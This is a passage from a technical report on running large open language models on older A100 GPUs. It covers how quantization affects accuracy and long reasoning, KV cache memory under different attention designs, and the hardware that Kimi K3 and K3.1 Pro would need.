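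Smaller groups reduce the accuracy loss but need more scale factors. A 16-bit scale factor adds 0.125 bits per weight in groups of 128 and 0.5 bits in groups of 32. Scale factors and layers kept at higher precision can bring a file's average bits per weight well above the number on its label. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a model card from a company that makes low-bit models, gives 2.8 bits per weight for a widely used "2-bit" version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 5.2 for a "4-bit" one.

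Quantizing attention layers to very few bits does much more harm than quantizing experts. *MODE* (2026), a study of MoE models that can also read images, reports that 2-bit experts noticeably reduced accuracy, while 2-bit attention made the model collapse. The paper attributes this to the fact that every token passes through the attention layers, while each expert handles only some tokens. This can't be the whole reason, since every token also passes through some of the degraded experts. Attention errors may also do more harm because the KV cache carries them forward to all later tokens.

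Attention layers are small, so keeping them at higher precision takes little extra memory. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model with 2-bit experts in which the attention weights take up 0.30 GB at 8.5 bits and the experts 17.5 GB at about 2.06 bits. Cutting attention to the same precision as the experts would save less than a quarter of a gigabyte. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a 4-bit version of Kimi K2 that keeps attention at even higher precision, leaving both it and the shared experts in 16 bits.

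Experts also differ in how sensitive they are to rounding. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified two-layer model, that experts which learn rare but important features produce weaker activations and are hurt more by rounding. They therefore give those experts more bits, and their tests on larger models such as Mixtral support the approach. How the bits are allocated matters most when there are few of them. *Q-Strata* (2026) reports that its allocation method reaches a perplexity of 12.14 on Mixtral at 1.75 bits, compared with 25.20 for an earlier method. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

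### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantization starts from a trained model, and the simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, first run sample text through the model. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has yet to round to offset the errors from earlier rounding. AWQ finds the channels that matter most for the sample text and rescales them to reduce their rounding error. Both methods need little enough compute to run on old hardware. *ProQuant* (2026) reports quantizing two models of 30 and 35 billion parameters on two A800s.

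In quantization-aware training, the model computes its answers with rounded weights while the training program updates a more precise copy, so the weights can adapt to the rounding. Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues (2025) write in *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* that the computation and memory this takes limit its use on large models. A developer that is already training the model can meet these requirements more easily.

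Several developers now publish their models at 4 bits. Besides DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, these include OpenAI's gpt-oss models (August 2025), with expert weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025), with expert weights in INT4. The 4-bit version of these models is the reference, so any accuracy loss comes from converting it to another 4-bit format or to fewer bits.

NVIDIA used a related method, quantization-aware distillation, for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. It started with a 16-bit teacher model of 74 billion parameters and trained a copy with 2-bit experts to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The main stage used 26 billion tokens. Since the model has 9 billion active parameters, training the copy and running the teacher would take roughly 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about nine days on a server with eight A100s at peak speed. Real training would be slower and would need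 more memory than that server has. NVIDIA has published the result, so others don't need to repeat the work.

### Losses from 8 bits to about 1 bit

Meituan found no loss in R1's scores on mathematics and general knowledge at 8 bits. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found no significant drop at 8 bits for agents, in ten combinations of model and task. They ran their models on A100s with 8-bit and 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the same setup an owner of old chips would use.

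The table gives results for fewer bits. Two further sources are *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), by Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, and *GEMQ* (2026), which presents a method for dividing bits among experts. In τ²-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer by calling software tools. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions.

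| Bits per weight | Model | Method | Test | 16-bit score | Low-bit score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Qwen3.6-27B | Post-training | Average of 15 tests | 85.1 | 85.0 | PrismML |
| 4 | Gemma-4-31B | AWQ | τ²-bench, telecom | 66.7 | 65.4 | Jang and colleagues |
| 4 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (MoE) | AWQ | τ²-bench, telecom | 98.2 | 96.3 | Jang and colleagues |
| 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GPTQ | MATH-500 | 85.6 | 71.6 | Lotfi and colleagues |
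| 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AWQ | MATH-500 | 85.6 | 47.0 | Lotfi and colleagues |
| 2.8 | Qwen3.6-27B | Post-training | Average of 15 tests | 85.1 | 72.7 | PrismML |
| 2.5 (experts) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (MoE) | GEMQ | Average of 7 short tests | 64.2 | 60.7 | *GEMQ* |
| 2.06 (experts) | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (MoE) | Distillation | GPQA Diamond | 88.8 | 86.4 | NVIDIA |
| 2 (experts) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (MoE) | GEMQ | Average of 7 short tests | 64.2 | 53.8 | *GEMQ* |
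| 1.71 | Ternary Bonsai 27B | PrismML's own | Average of 15 tests | 85.1 | 80.5 | PrismML |
| 1.125 | 1-bit Bonsai 27B | PrismML's own | Average of 15 tests | 85.1 | 76.1 | PrismML |

The widths in the 3-bit and 4-bit rows are nominal and don't include scale factors. The two Bonsai models are versions of Qwen3.6-27B. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, each weight is −1, 0 or +1 in the ternary model and −1 or +1 in the 1-bit model, multiplied by a scale factor for its group.

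With conventional methods, most of the accuracy loss occurs between 4 and 2 bits. *Any-Rate* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also describes a steep drop in this range. The paper's own method, which stores a model at several precisions in one file, keeps only 69% of the 16-bit accuracy at 2 bits.

Model size matters too. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table is an extreme case. With the same 3-bit AWQ method, a 14-billion-parameter model in the study by Lotfi and colleagues lost 4 points on average. That fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the much larger DeepSeek models lose little at 4 bits. But it is weak evidence that a trillion-parameter model would stay accurate at 2 bits, because the MoE models in these 2-bit studies have well under 100 billion parameters.

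Below 3 bits, the method can matter more than the number of bits. According to PrismML, its 1.71-bit model scores almost 8 points higher than the conventional 2.8-bit version of the same model. PrismML ran that comparison itself and has an interest in the outcome. NVIDIA reports that its 2-bit model scores 2.4 to 4.9 points lower than the 16-bit one on eleven of fourteen tests. It calls the quantization "lossy by design" and argues that a large model at 2 bits is better than a smaller one at 4 bits in the same memory.

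### Long reasoning and agentic work

Many people expect low precision to hurt long tasks more than short ones because errors accumulate. If rounding caused one fatal mistake in every 100,000 tokens, it would ruin one in 200 answers of 500 tokens, but almost one in five answers of 20,000 tokens. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, which reasoning models often do.

There is good evidence that models with weights below 4 bits lose more accuracy on long reasoning than on short questions. PrismML reports that the 2.8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B scores 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a test of short knowledge questions, compared with 93.4 at 16 bits. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition that requires long reasoning, the score falls from 93.3 to 57.5. Someone who tried the model on a few short questions might not notice the loss.

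Lotfi and colleagues found that their small model made 72 errors on MATH-500 in 16 bits and 265 with 3-bit AWQ. In 120 of the 193 additional errors, the model reached the correct answer during its reasoning but failed to settle on it. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from failing to stop rather than from a gradual build-up of wrong steps. The model's average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Rounding had the largest effect where the original model's next-token prediction was uncertain, and there the 3-bit model more often produced words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Lowering the probability of those words reduced failures to settle on a correct answer by up to 58% without retraining.

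Longer reasoning can also cancel the speed gained from using fewer bits. The chip reads a quarter less weight data per token at 3 bits than at 4. But with 3-bit GPTQ, the small model's reasoning was 32% longer than at 16 bits, while at 4 bits it stayed close to the original length. The chip therefore reads about the same amount of data per answer at 3 bits as at 4, and the 3-bit answers are worse.

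Better calibration can recover some of the lost accuracy. *QDA* (2026), which describes a system in which AI agents design quantization recipes, reports that one low-bit version hit the length limit on 12 of 191 long answers, compared with 3 for the original model. The system then tuned the scale factors on 1,200 of the low-bit model's own long answers. The final version scored 1.3 points higher than the best public recipe.

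Very low precision can also reduce accuracy on short tests. Quantizing DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 2 bits with GEMQ lowers its MMLU score from 54.9 to 28.6, where guessing would score 25. For the model NVIDIA tested, the largest loss is in factual recall, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience dropping from 21.8% to 16.9%. Its score on the long tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 drops from 53.9 to 51.0. Distillation on long agentic examples may have protected the skills NVIDIA cared about most, while facts lost from the weights are harder to restore.

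The 1-bit Bonsai model loses accuracy fairly evenly across categories when the loss is measured by how much the failure rate grows. PrismML's scores, listed by category by LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, fall from 95.3 to 91.7 in mathematics and from 80.0 to 66.0 in agentic work and tool calling. The failure rate therefore rises from 4.7% to 8.3% in mathematics and from 20% to 34% in tool use, a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8 in both. In the other four categories the factor is between about 1.5 and 1.6. Much of the model's apparent strength in mathematics comes from tests that were too easy for the original model.

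The study by Jang and colleagues is the most direct test of agents at 4 bits. None of its ten combinations of model and task showed a significant change in the final score. In one of them, however, the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were mistakes it also made at 16 bits, but less often. The score hardly changed because the test ends an episode only after ten failed calls, and the agent usually recovered. With a limit of two, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions would have grown from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

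Only one other combination showed a significant rise in errors, from 0.26% to 1.21% of calls, and the Qwen3.6 models showed none. Prompting the agent to diagnose and correct each failed call removed the damage. Four-bit agents therefore seem about as capable as the originals when they can try again, but some are less reliable when a single wrong call would ruin the task. The telecom episodes had a median of about 16 agent turns, so the study doesn't show what happens over hours of work.

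### The lowest precision that keeps the same model

A low-bit copy can reasonably count as the same model if its scores on long tasks stay within normal variation between runs and its answers are about as long as the original's. The evidence supports this down to about 4 bits for the experts, with attention and other sensitive layers kept at higher precision. Operators who plan to run agents should still compare the number of failed tool calls as well as the final scores.

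At 3 bits, a large model may lose only a few points, but the evidence on long reasoning is poor enough that its owner should treat it as a weaker model. At 2 bits and below, even the best versions fail measurably more often than the originals, though they can still be very capable. NVIDIA's 2-bit model takes up 22 GB and scores 51.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 16 bits needs about 70 GB and scores 44.4. On hardware with little memory, the best choice may therefore be a low-bit version of a larger model, despite its lost accuracy.

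## Long reasoning on A100s and the memory limit on context

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. This text, the reasoning trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the computation used to generate it is called reasoning-time compute. More reasoning-time compute usually produces better answers to hard problems. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, when given a larger budget of thinking tokens, does about as well as the much larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but remains behind on factual knowledge and the hardest agentic work. An owner of old chips can therefore partly make up for limited memory by running a smaller model and giving it more time to reason.

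Longer reasoning also takes more memory. For every token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model produces a new token, the layer compares that token's query, a third list, with all the earlier keys and mixes the earlier values according to how well their keys match the query. The server stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. A reasoning token takes up as much space there as a prompt token, and it normally stays until the answer is finished.

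### How many bytes each token adds

In the original design, every attention head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention (GQA) saves memory by letting several heads share one set. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the formula for its cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, has 126 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. In BF16, each token adds 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 516 KB.

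DeepSeek's V3 and R1 use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list called a latent. The cache stores the 512 numbers of the latent and 64 more that encode the token's position:

bytes per token = layers × (latent size + position size) × bytes per number

With 61 layers, that makes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or 70 KB. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's account of fitting the model to its hardware, gives the same values for both models.

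A trace of 32,768 tokens therefore takes up 2.3 GB of memory with R1 and 16.9 GB with Llama 3.1 405B. Based on the figures in *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), storing separate keys and values for all of V3's heads would take 57 times as much memory as MLA. A trace of the same length would then take up 131 GB, which is more memory than an A100 has.

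### R1 on sixteen A100s

Meituan's INT8 version of R1 takes up 671 GB of the 1,280 GB of memory on sixteen A100s. Suppose the serving software and its working space need about another 130 GB. That leaves 480 GB (30 GB per chip) for the cache, enough for 208 traces of 32,768 tokens.

Plain tensor parallelism falls far short of that number. It divides the attention heads among the chips, and with GQA this divides the cache too, so eight KV heads split evenly across eight chips. MLA in effect has only one KV head, and every chip needs the whole cache entry for its own share of the query heads. *TPLA* (2025) points out that each device must then hold a full copy, however many devices there are. All sixteen A100s therefore store the same traces, and 30 GB is enough for 13 traces.

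This copying can eliminate MLA's advantage. Across eight chips, Llama 3.1 405B stores 65 KB per token on each chip, while R1 stores 70 KB.

Data-parallel attention avoids the copies by giving each request to one chip. According to SGLang's documentation, that chip computes the request's attention and keeps the only copy of its cache. The chips still share the expert layers, so they exchange tokens before and after each one. Each of the sixteen chips holds 13 traces, so 208 fit again. The developer ispobock (2024), who added this feature to SGLang, measured 67% higher decode throughput and 20% higher prefill throughput for DeepSeek-V2 on eight H100s.

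The figure of 208 doesn't account for the extra attention weights each chip must hold. A chip that runs all the heads needs all the attention weights rather than a sixteenth of them. R1's layer dimensions imply about 11.4 billion attention parameters, so each chip has to hold 11.4 GB in INT8 instead of 0.7 GB. That leaves only about 19 GB per chip for the cache, enough for 8 traces per chip, or 128 in total.

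A newer method, decode context parallelism, spreads each trace over the chips by token position. With sixteen chips, the first stores tokens 0, 16, 32 and so on. Each chip computes attention over the tokens it holds, and according to SGLang the merged result is exact. The attention weights can stay divided, so all 208 traces fit, but the chips must communicate more in every layer. The project behind vLLM, another widely used serving program, reports that the method gives three times the throughput of plain tensor parallelism on identical GPUs for agents with long contexts (vLLM, 2026).

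The next table shows the estimated effect on R1. The speeds are upper limits for the point when every trace has reached its full length, and they exclude communication time.

| Method | Copies of each trace's cache | Attention weights per chip | Traces that fit | Highest total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 16 | 0.7 GB | 13 | 590 tokens/s |
| Data-parallel attention | 1 | 11.4 GB | 128 | 3,200 tokens/s |
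| Decode context parallelism | 1 | 0.7 GB | 208 | 4,800 tokens/s |

The A100's age matters in the second and third rows in a way it did not for reading weights. All 128 of R1's heads work on the same latent, so each byte the chip reads from the cache is used in about 240 operations. An A100 can do only about 150 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can attend to long traces. An H100 can do about 295, so it is still limited by memory bandwidth. At full length, attention takes more than seven times as much arithmetic per token as R1's active weights do.

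### What happens when the cache is full

When its cache is full, a server can make new requests wait, or it can delete one request's cache and re-read the text later. LMCache, a project that extends the cache beyond the GPU, describes the second option as slow for a user who comes back to a long conversation. For a reasoning trace, re-reading takes little time compared with writing. Sixteen A100s could in theory re-read 32,768 tokens in about a second, roughly half of it spent on attention. In practice they would probably need several seconds, but writing those tokens took minutes. Running out of cache therefore delays answers but does not usually prevent them.

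The greater loss is in batch size, because a chip that holds fewer traces generates fewer tokens each time it reads the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Together with SGLang*, running R1 on sixteen H20s with data-parallel attention. Each chip generated 43 tokens a second with one request per chip, 278 with eight, 675 with 32 and 714 with 48. Over the same range, the speed for each user fell from 43 tokens a second to about 15.

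Those requests had at most 5,632 tokens each, so 48 of them took up about 19 GB of cache per chip. With traces of 32,768 tokens, 48 would need 110 GB per chip, more than the H20's 96 GB of memory. In the A100 example, 8 traces fit on each chip with data-parallel attention. On the H20 curve, a batch of 8 gives about 40% of the throughput of a batch of 32. The A100 has more compute and less memory bandwidth than the H20, so its curve will differ somewhat, but most of its throughput gains also come at small batch sizes.

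Even a single user can fill the cache through parallel sampling, in which the model attempts the same problem many times and a majority vote or a checking program picks the answer. The attempts can share one cache for the prompt, but each needs its own for the reasoning. With R1, 64 attempts of 32,768 tokens take up 147 GB. They fit together on sixteen A100s with either of the two newer methods, while plain tensor parallelism needs five rounds. Running the attempts together takes much less time than running them one after another, because they share each read of the weights. Parallel sampling is therefore a good use of old hardware, as long as the cache has room.

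### Compressing, discarding and moving the cache

Quantization can shrink the cache just as it shrinks weights. If R1's latent used 8 bits per number and the 64 position numbers stayed at 16, an entry would shrink from 1,152 bytes to 640, plus a few bytes for scale factors. About 375 traces would then fit in the memory that previously held 208. DeepSeek uses this mix of precisions in V4, and AppMana's conversion for newer chips uses 584 bytes for an entry that would take 1,024 in BF16.

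On chips with FP8 circuits, 8-bit attention can also be faster. On the H20, Zhang and colleagues made the attention calculation about 70% faster than in BF16. Overall throughput rose by 16.9% at 56 requests per chip, and by less in small batches. An A100 cannot run the FP8 calculation, but it can store the cache in 8 bits and expand the numbers before attention.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on DeepSeek's September 2026 model, describes a cache that stores 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek used quantization-aware training for it and found only a marginal loss in quality. The cache for the most recent tokens stays in FP8 because it proved sensitive to rounding. DeepSeek expands the 4-bit entries to a wider format before attention, partly so that the cache works on chips without 4-bit arithmetic circuits. An old chip can therefore get the full memory saving.

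Eviction permanently discards old cache entries. The simplest form keeps only a sliding window of recent tokens. Zhao, Deng and colleagues warn that this compromises reasoning over long contexts. A proof, for example, may depend on a result the model derived 20,000 tokens earlier. A sliding window is safer when the developer trains the model with it and lets some layers attend to every token. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, 50 layers use a sliding window and 10 attend to everything. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model architectures, calculates that each new token's entries take up 870 KB, of which only 51 KB is in the layers that keep every token. Once the windows are full, the cache therefore grows by 51 KB per token.

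Offloading moves part of the cache to the server's ordinary memory, which is cheap and plentiful. For R1, this is useful only while a request is paused. R1 attends to every earlier token, so a trace's 2.3 GB cache would have to cross the link between the CPU and GPU for each new token. On an A100, that link carries at most about 32 GB a second in each direction, which limits generation to 14 tokens a second, shared among all the offloaded traces on the chip.

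If a model needs only a few earlier tokens at each step, part of its cache can be kept outside GPU memory. LMSYS keeps the rarely used part of V4's cache in ordinary memory and fetches entries as the model selects them. This raised peak throughput by up to three times on two B200s running V4-Flash, with 200,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output.

### Sparse and linear attention

Sparse attention attends to only some of the earlier tokens. In DeepSeek V3.2, the model before V4, an indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 32,768-token trace, this cuts the main attention work to a sixteenth, which eases the A100's arithmetic limit.

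Sparse attention in DeepSeek V3.2 does not save memory, because any token might be selected later. The cache has to hold every token, plus the indexer's keys. Raschka calculates that V3.2 needs 85,888 bytes per token at 16 bits, 22% more than V3.

V4 also compresses the history. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and attend to only some of the entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the entries. A separate window keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%.

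V4.1-Flash also shares caches between layers. It has 40 layers but only four separate caches for the long-range history, three of which merge tokens in pairs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that this cache takes 890 bytes per token with 4-bit storage. The computation per token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

All rows except the last use 16-bit storage. The table omits the V4 models' short window of recent tokens, which has a fixed size. The values for the first two models come from Zhao, Deng and colleagues, and those for the next five from Raschka.

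| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Trace of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | GQA | 516 KB | 16.9 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | MLA | 70 KB | 2.3 GB |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | MLA, sparse | 86 KB | 2.8 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | MLA, sparse | 83 KB | 2.7 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Compressed, partly sparse | 9.8 KB | 0.32 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Compressed, partly sparse | 6.9 KB | 0.23 GB |
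| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 16-bit | Compressed, sparse, shared | 3.2 KB | 0.10 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, as released | The same, in 4 bits | 0.89 KB | 0.03 GB |

Linear attention replaces the growing list with a state of fixed size, a table of numbers that the layer updates with each token, so a request needs as much memory after a million tokens as after a thousand. A fixed state can't preserve every detail of a long text, so most developers combine linear layers with ordinary ones. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, only 12 of 48 layers add to the cache. Raschka puts the model's cache at 24.6 KB per token, a quarter of what it would be if every layer added to it.

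Kimi K3 combines MLA, whose memory use grows with the text, with a form of linear attention called KDA, which takes up a fixed amount of memory from the start of each request. Decode context parallelism divides only the MLA part, according to SGLang. This leaves more room for long traces, but the KDA states still limit how many requests can run at once. K3.1 Pro pairs KDA with sparse attention, according to ITHome (2026).

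### Which of these run on Ampere chips

MLA already works on A100s, as Meituan's tests with R1 showed. Data-parallel attention divides the work and doesn't need any number format the A100 lacks. The newer forms of attention depend on code that developers usually write first for recent chips. AppMana notes that the standard vLLM code for V4's sparse attention is written for Hopper chips or later, so AppMana wrote a version for Ampere cards that stores the cache in INT8.

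The best measurements of sparse attention on Ampere come from yobo2u's tests of V4-Flash on eight A800s. The model generated 166 to 222 tokens a second for one user, with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Longer contexts seem to have slowed it only a little, but speculative decoding may have hidden some of the slowdown, because the model accepted about 3 drafted tokens per pass on the shortest prompts and 5.1 on the longest. LMSYS tested newer chips with contexts of up to 900,000 tokens, and speed fell by less than 10%.

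yobo2u set the server's limit at 1,048,576 tokens, eight times the longest prompt in the test, and AppMana's claim of a million tokens on 24 GB cards has no published measurements behind it. It is therefore well established that V4-Flash can use contexts of 128,000 tokens on this generation of chips, and plausible that it can use a million.

The other remedies are less well supported on A100s. Zhang and colleagues' fast FP8 attention uses instructions that only Hopper has. LMSYS measured its offloading method on B200s, and the launch software that includes it does not support Ampere. ITHome describes a version of K3.1 Pro that was ready for Huawei's Ascend chips on the day of release, but Huawei's engineers had to write and tune new code for the attention layers.

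V4.1-Flash would be an attractive model for an A100 owner. Its 552 billion main parameters take up about 276 GB at 4 bits. Another 196 billion are in lookup tables, whose entries the server can fetch from ordinary memory. Eight A100s have enough memory for the model, but its indexer computes in FP4, so someone would have to write a substitute, as developers did for V4-Flash.

### Length, speed and the number of users

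For one user, A100s barely limit the length of reasoning. R1's context is limited to about 128,000 tokens, which take up about 9 GB of cache. Even if every chip holds a full copy of the cache, it fits in the 30 GB available on each of the sixteen chips. It also fits on eight A100s with 4-bit weights, where each chip has more than 30 GB free. With V4-Flash, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 7 GB at 16 bits.

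Long reasoning affects speed somewhat more. When sixteen A100s generate a token for a single user, each chip reads 2.3 GB of weights. With plain tensor parallelism, each chip also reads 2.3 GB of cache per token by the end of a 32,768-token trace, so the maximum speed falls from 880 tokens a second to 440. Real servers run far below both figures, so the user would notice a smaller difference. At 40 tokens a second, about what one user got from R1 on the H20s, a trace of that length takes 14 minutes. V4-Flash on eight A800s would generate it in under three minutes.

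The main limit is how many long traces can run at once, which depends more on the amount of memory than on the age of the chip. Sixteen H100s have the same memory as sixteen 80 GB A100s and hold the same 208 traces, though they process them faster. Sixteen B200s would hold about 900. A service with thousands of users would need several times as many A100s as B200s, while a small group working on hard problems might never reach the limit.

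Changes in model design have also eased this limit more than new chips have. Memory per chip grew by a factor of 2.25 from the A100 to the B200, while the cache per token shrank by a factor of 10 from R1 to V4-Flash at the same precision, and by a factor of 79 from R1 to V4.1-Flash as released. Someone with old chips can download the newer models, but has to wait for attention code that runs on those chips or write it themselves.

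## Kimi K3.1 Pro and whether open models outgrow old hardware

The cache per token has shrunk since R1, but the weights of the largest open models have grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1. Whether A100 owners can keep up depends on how many chips such a model takes, how fast it runs on them, and how soon a smaller model can do the same work.

### Why 18 A100s are not enough

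Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a finished text predictor to reason and use tools. The parameter count stayed the same, so K3.1 Pro's files are probably about as large as K3's. K3's download is 1,561 GB, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs. That is too large for 18 A100s, which could hold the 1,400 GB that the files would take up at exactly 4 bits per parameter.

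The extra 161 GB comes from the format. In K3, only the experts that the router chooses among have 4-bit weights, as Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, the model card of a converted version, shows. They contain about 2,745 billion parameters, and the scale factors of MXFP4 bring each one to 4.25 bits:

2,745 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,458 GB

The 55 billion parameters that every token uses add 110 GB at 16 bits. That makes 1,568 GB, within 1% of the measured size.

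Twenty A100s can therefore hold the weights, with only 39 GB left across all of them. Three servers with 24 A100s in total leave about 360 GB, or 15 GB per chip, for the cache and working space.

Splitting the model across 24 chips is awkward, however. Hyperstack points out that tensor parallelism has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and the width of its layers, 7,168 numbers, into equal parts, and 7,168 isn't divisible by 24. The largest number that divides both is 32, and 16, the next largest, provides too little memory. Plain tensor parallelism therefore requires 32 A100s in four servers.

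Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each server a block of consecutive layers. The 93 layers of Moonshot AI's K3 would form three blocks of 31, and each server would use tensor parallelism only among its own eight chips. The vLLM recipe for K3 lists a two-server version of this arrangement, and Lambda, another cloud company, ran it on sixteen B200s. A three-server version on A100s is plausible but untested.

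### How fast it would run

Hyperstack's run is the closest published test to an A100 cluster. It used 32 PCIe H100s, which have as much memory as 80 GB A100s, almost the same bandwidth and, like them, no FP4 circuits. The model's experts ran through Marlin, the weight-only program that some H200 owners use for V4-Flash. One user got 5.8 tokens a second, and four users together got 14.

The network between servers may explain such low speeds, since memory bandwidth would allow far higher ones. For each token, the chips read about 26 GB of expert weights and up to 110 GB of 16-bit weights, or up to 136 GB in all. With each chip reading 2 TB a second, 32 chips could read enough for about 470 tokens a second. But Hyperstack had connected its four servers by ordinary Ethernet, and tensor parallelism normally exchanges results twice in every layer, or 186 times per token. Each token took 172 milliseconds,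 so if the exchanges took up nearly all of that time, each lasted about 0.9 milliseconds, which is plausible for 32 chips on such a network.

On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, the user local0state reported 16.8 tokens a second for one user on sixteen H200s in two servers, and 147 tokens a second in total with 54 requests at once. local0state attributes the single-user speed to the work of expanding 4-bit weights, but that is unlikely to be the main cause. Together, those chips can read 136 GB of weights in under 2 milliseconds, and each token took about 60 milliseconds, so even a severalfold slowdown in handling the weights would account for little of the time.

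A rough estimate of K3's speed on A100s comes from yobo2u's test of V4-Flash. Eight A800s took 18.5 milliseconds for one pass through 43 layers, or 0.43 milliseconds per layer, most of it overhead. At that pace, K3's 93 layers would take 40 milliseconds, and reading its heavier weights would add up to 8 more. With software as well tuned as yobo2u's, three servers in a pipeline might then generate about 20 tokens a second for one user, while bandwidth alone would allow at most 120. Four servers on a slow network would probably do no better than Hyperstack's.

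Speculative decoding could help considerably. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that it raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen GB300s, NVIDIA chips with native FP4 and much faster links between servers.

Hyperstack also claims the full million-token context, but its server's log shows a cache with room for 140,352 tokens. K3's cache takes about 27.6 KB per token, and under plain tensor parallelism every chip keeps a full copy of it. A million tokens would take 29 GB per chip, but each chip had only about 11 GB free. To fit the full context, an operator would have to divide the cache among the chips, for example with decode context parallelism.

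Renting old chips to run K3 for one person is poor value. At Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour, generating 5.8 tokens a second costs about $3,000 per million tokens. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre. Running a private copy at that speed makes sense mainly for someone who already owns the chips or wants to keep the work private from a provider.

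### The attention layers on an A100

As of early November 2026, nobody seems to have published a run of K3 or K3.1 Pro on A100s. At launch, vLLM supported K3 on Hopper, Blackwell and AMD's MI355X. vLLM's ready-made package also requires NVIDIA driver version 580 or later, so the owner of an old server may have to update the driver first.

Running K3 itself on older chips looks feasible. Most of its layers use a linear attention called KDA. The vLLM project wrote a fast KDA program for recent chips and a slower one in Triton, a language that compiles for many kinds of GPU. Triton code also covers Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the output of much earlier layers. The remaining attention layers use MLA, which already works on A100s with R1. Hyperstack's MLA program for decode is tuned for Hopper, so an A100 owner would need a different one. Most of the work would be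 combining existing pieces and testing the model's answers.

Early software can still make a model impossible to run on chips with little memory. In July, local0state found that vLLM's K3 version put 127 to 130 GB of weights on each H200, whether 16 or 32 chips shared the model. That is more than any A100 can hold. The same files loaded correctly in SGLang.

K3.1 Pro needs more new code than K3 because, according to IT之家, Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with gated sparse attention. AppMana's sparse-attention code for DeepSeek V4 suggests a small team could write a version for Ampere cards. Until someone does, A100 owners can probably get K3 running sooner than K3.1 Pro.

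### How fast open models have grown

The table lists leading open models since R1. The last column shows how many 80 GB A100s are needed to hold the weights at exactly 4 bits per parameter, not counting the cache. The active-parameter count for V4 Pro comes from vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | A100s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5 |
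| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 18 (20 for the real file) |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | 18 (probably 20) |

The parameter count of the largest of these models grew 4.2-fold in eighteen months, from R1 to K3. The memory they need in their published formats grew less, from 671 GB to 1,561 GB, because DeepSeek released R1 in 8 bits per weight and Moonshot released K3 mostly in 4. Developers cannot easily halve the bits again, since models lose accuracy below 4 bits.

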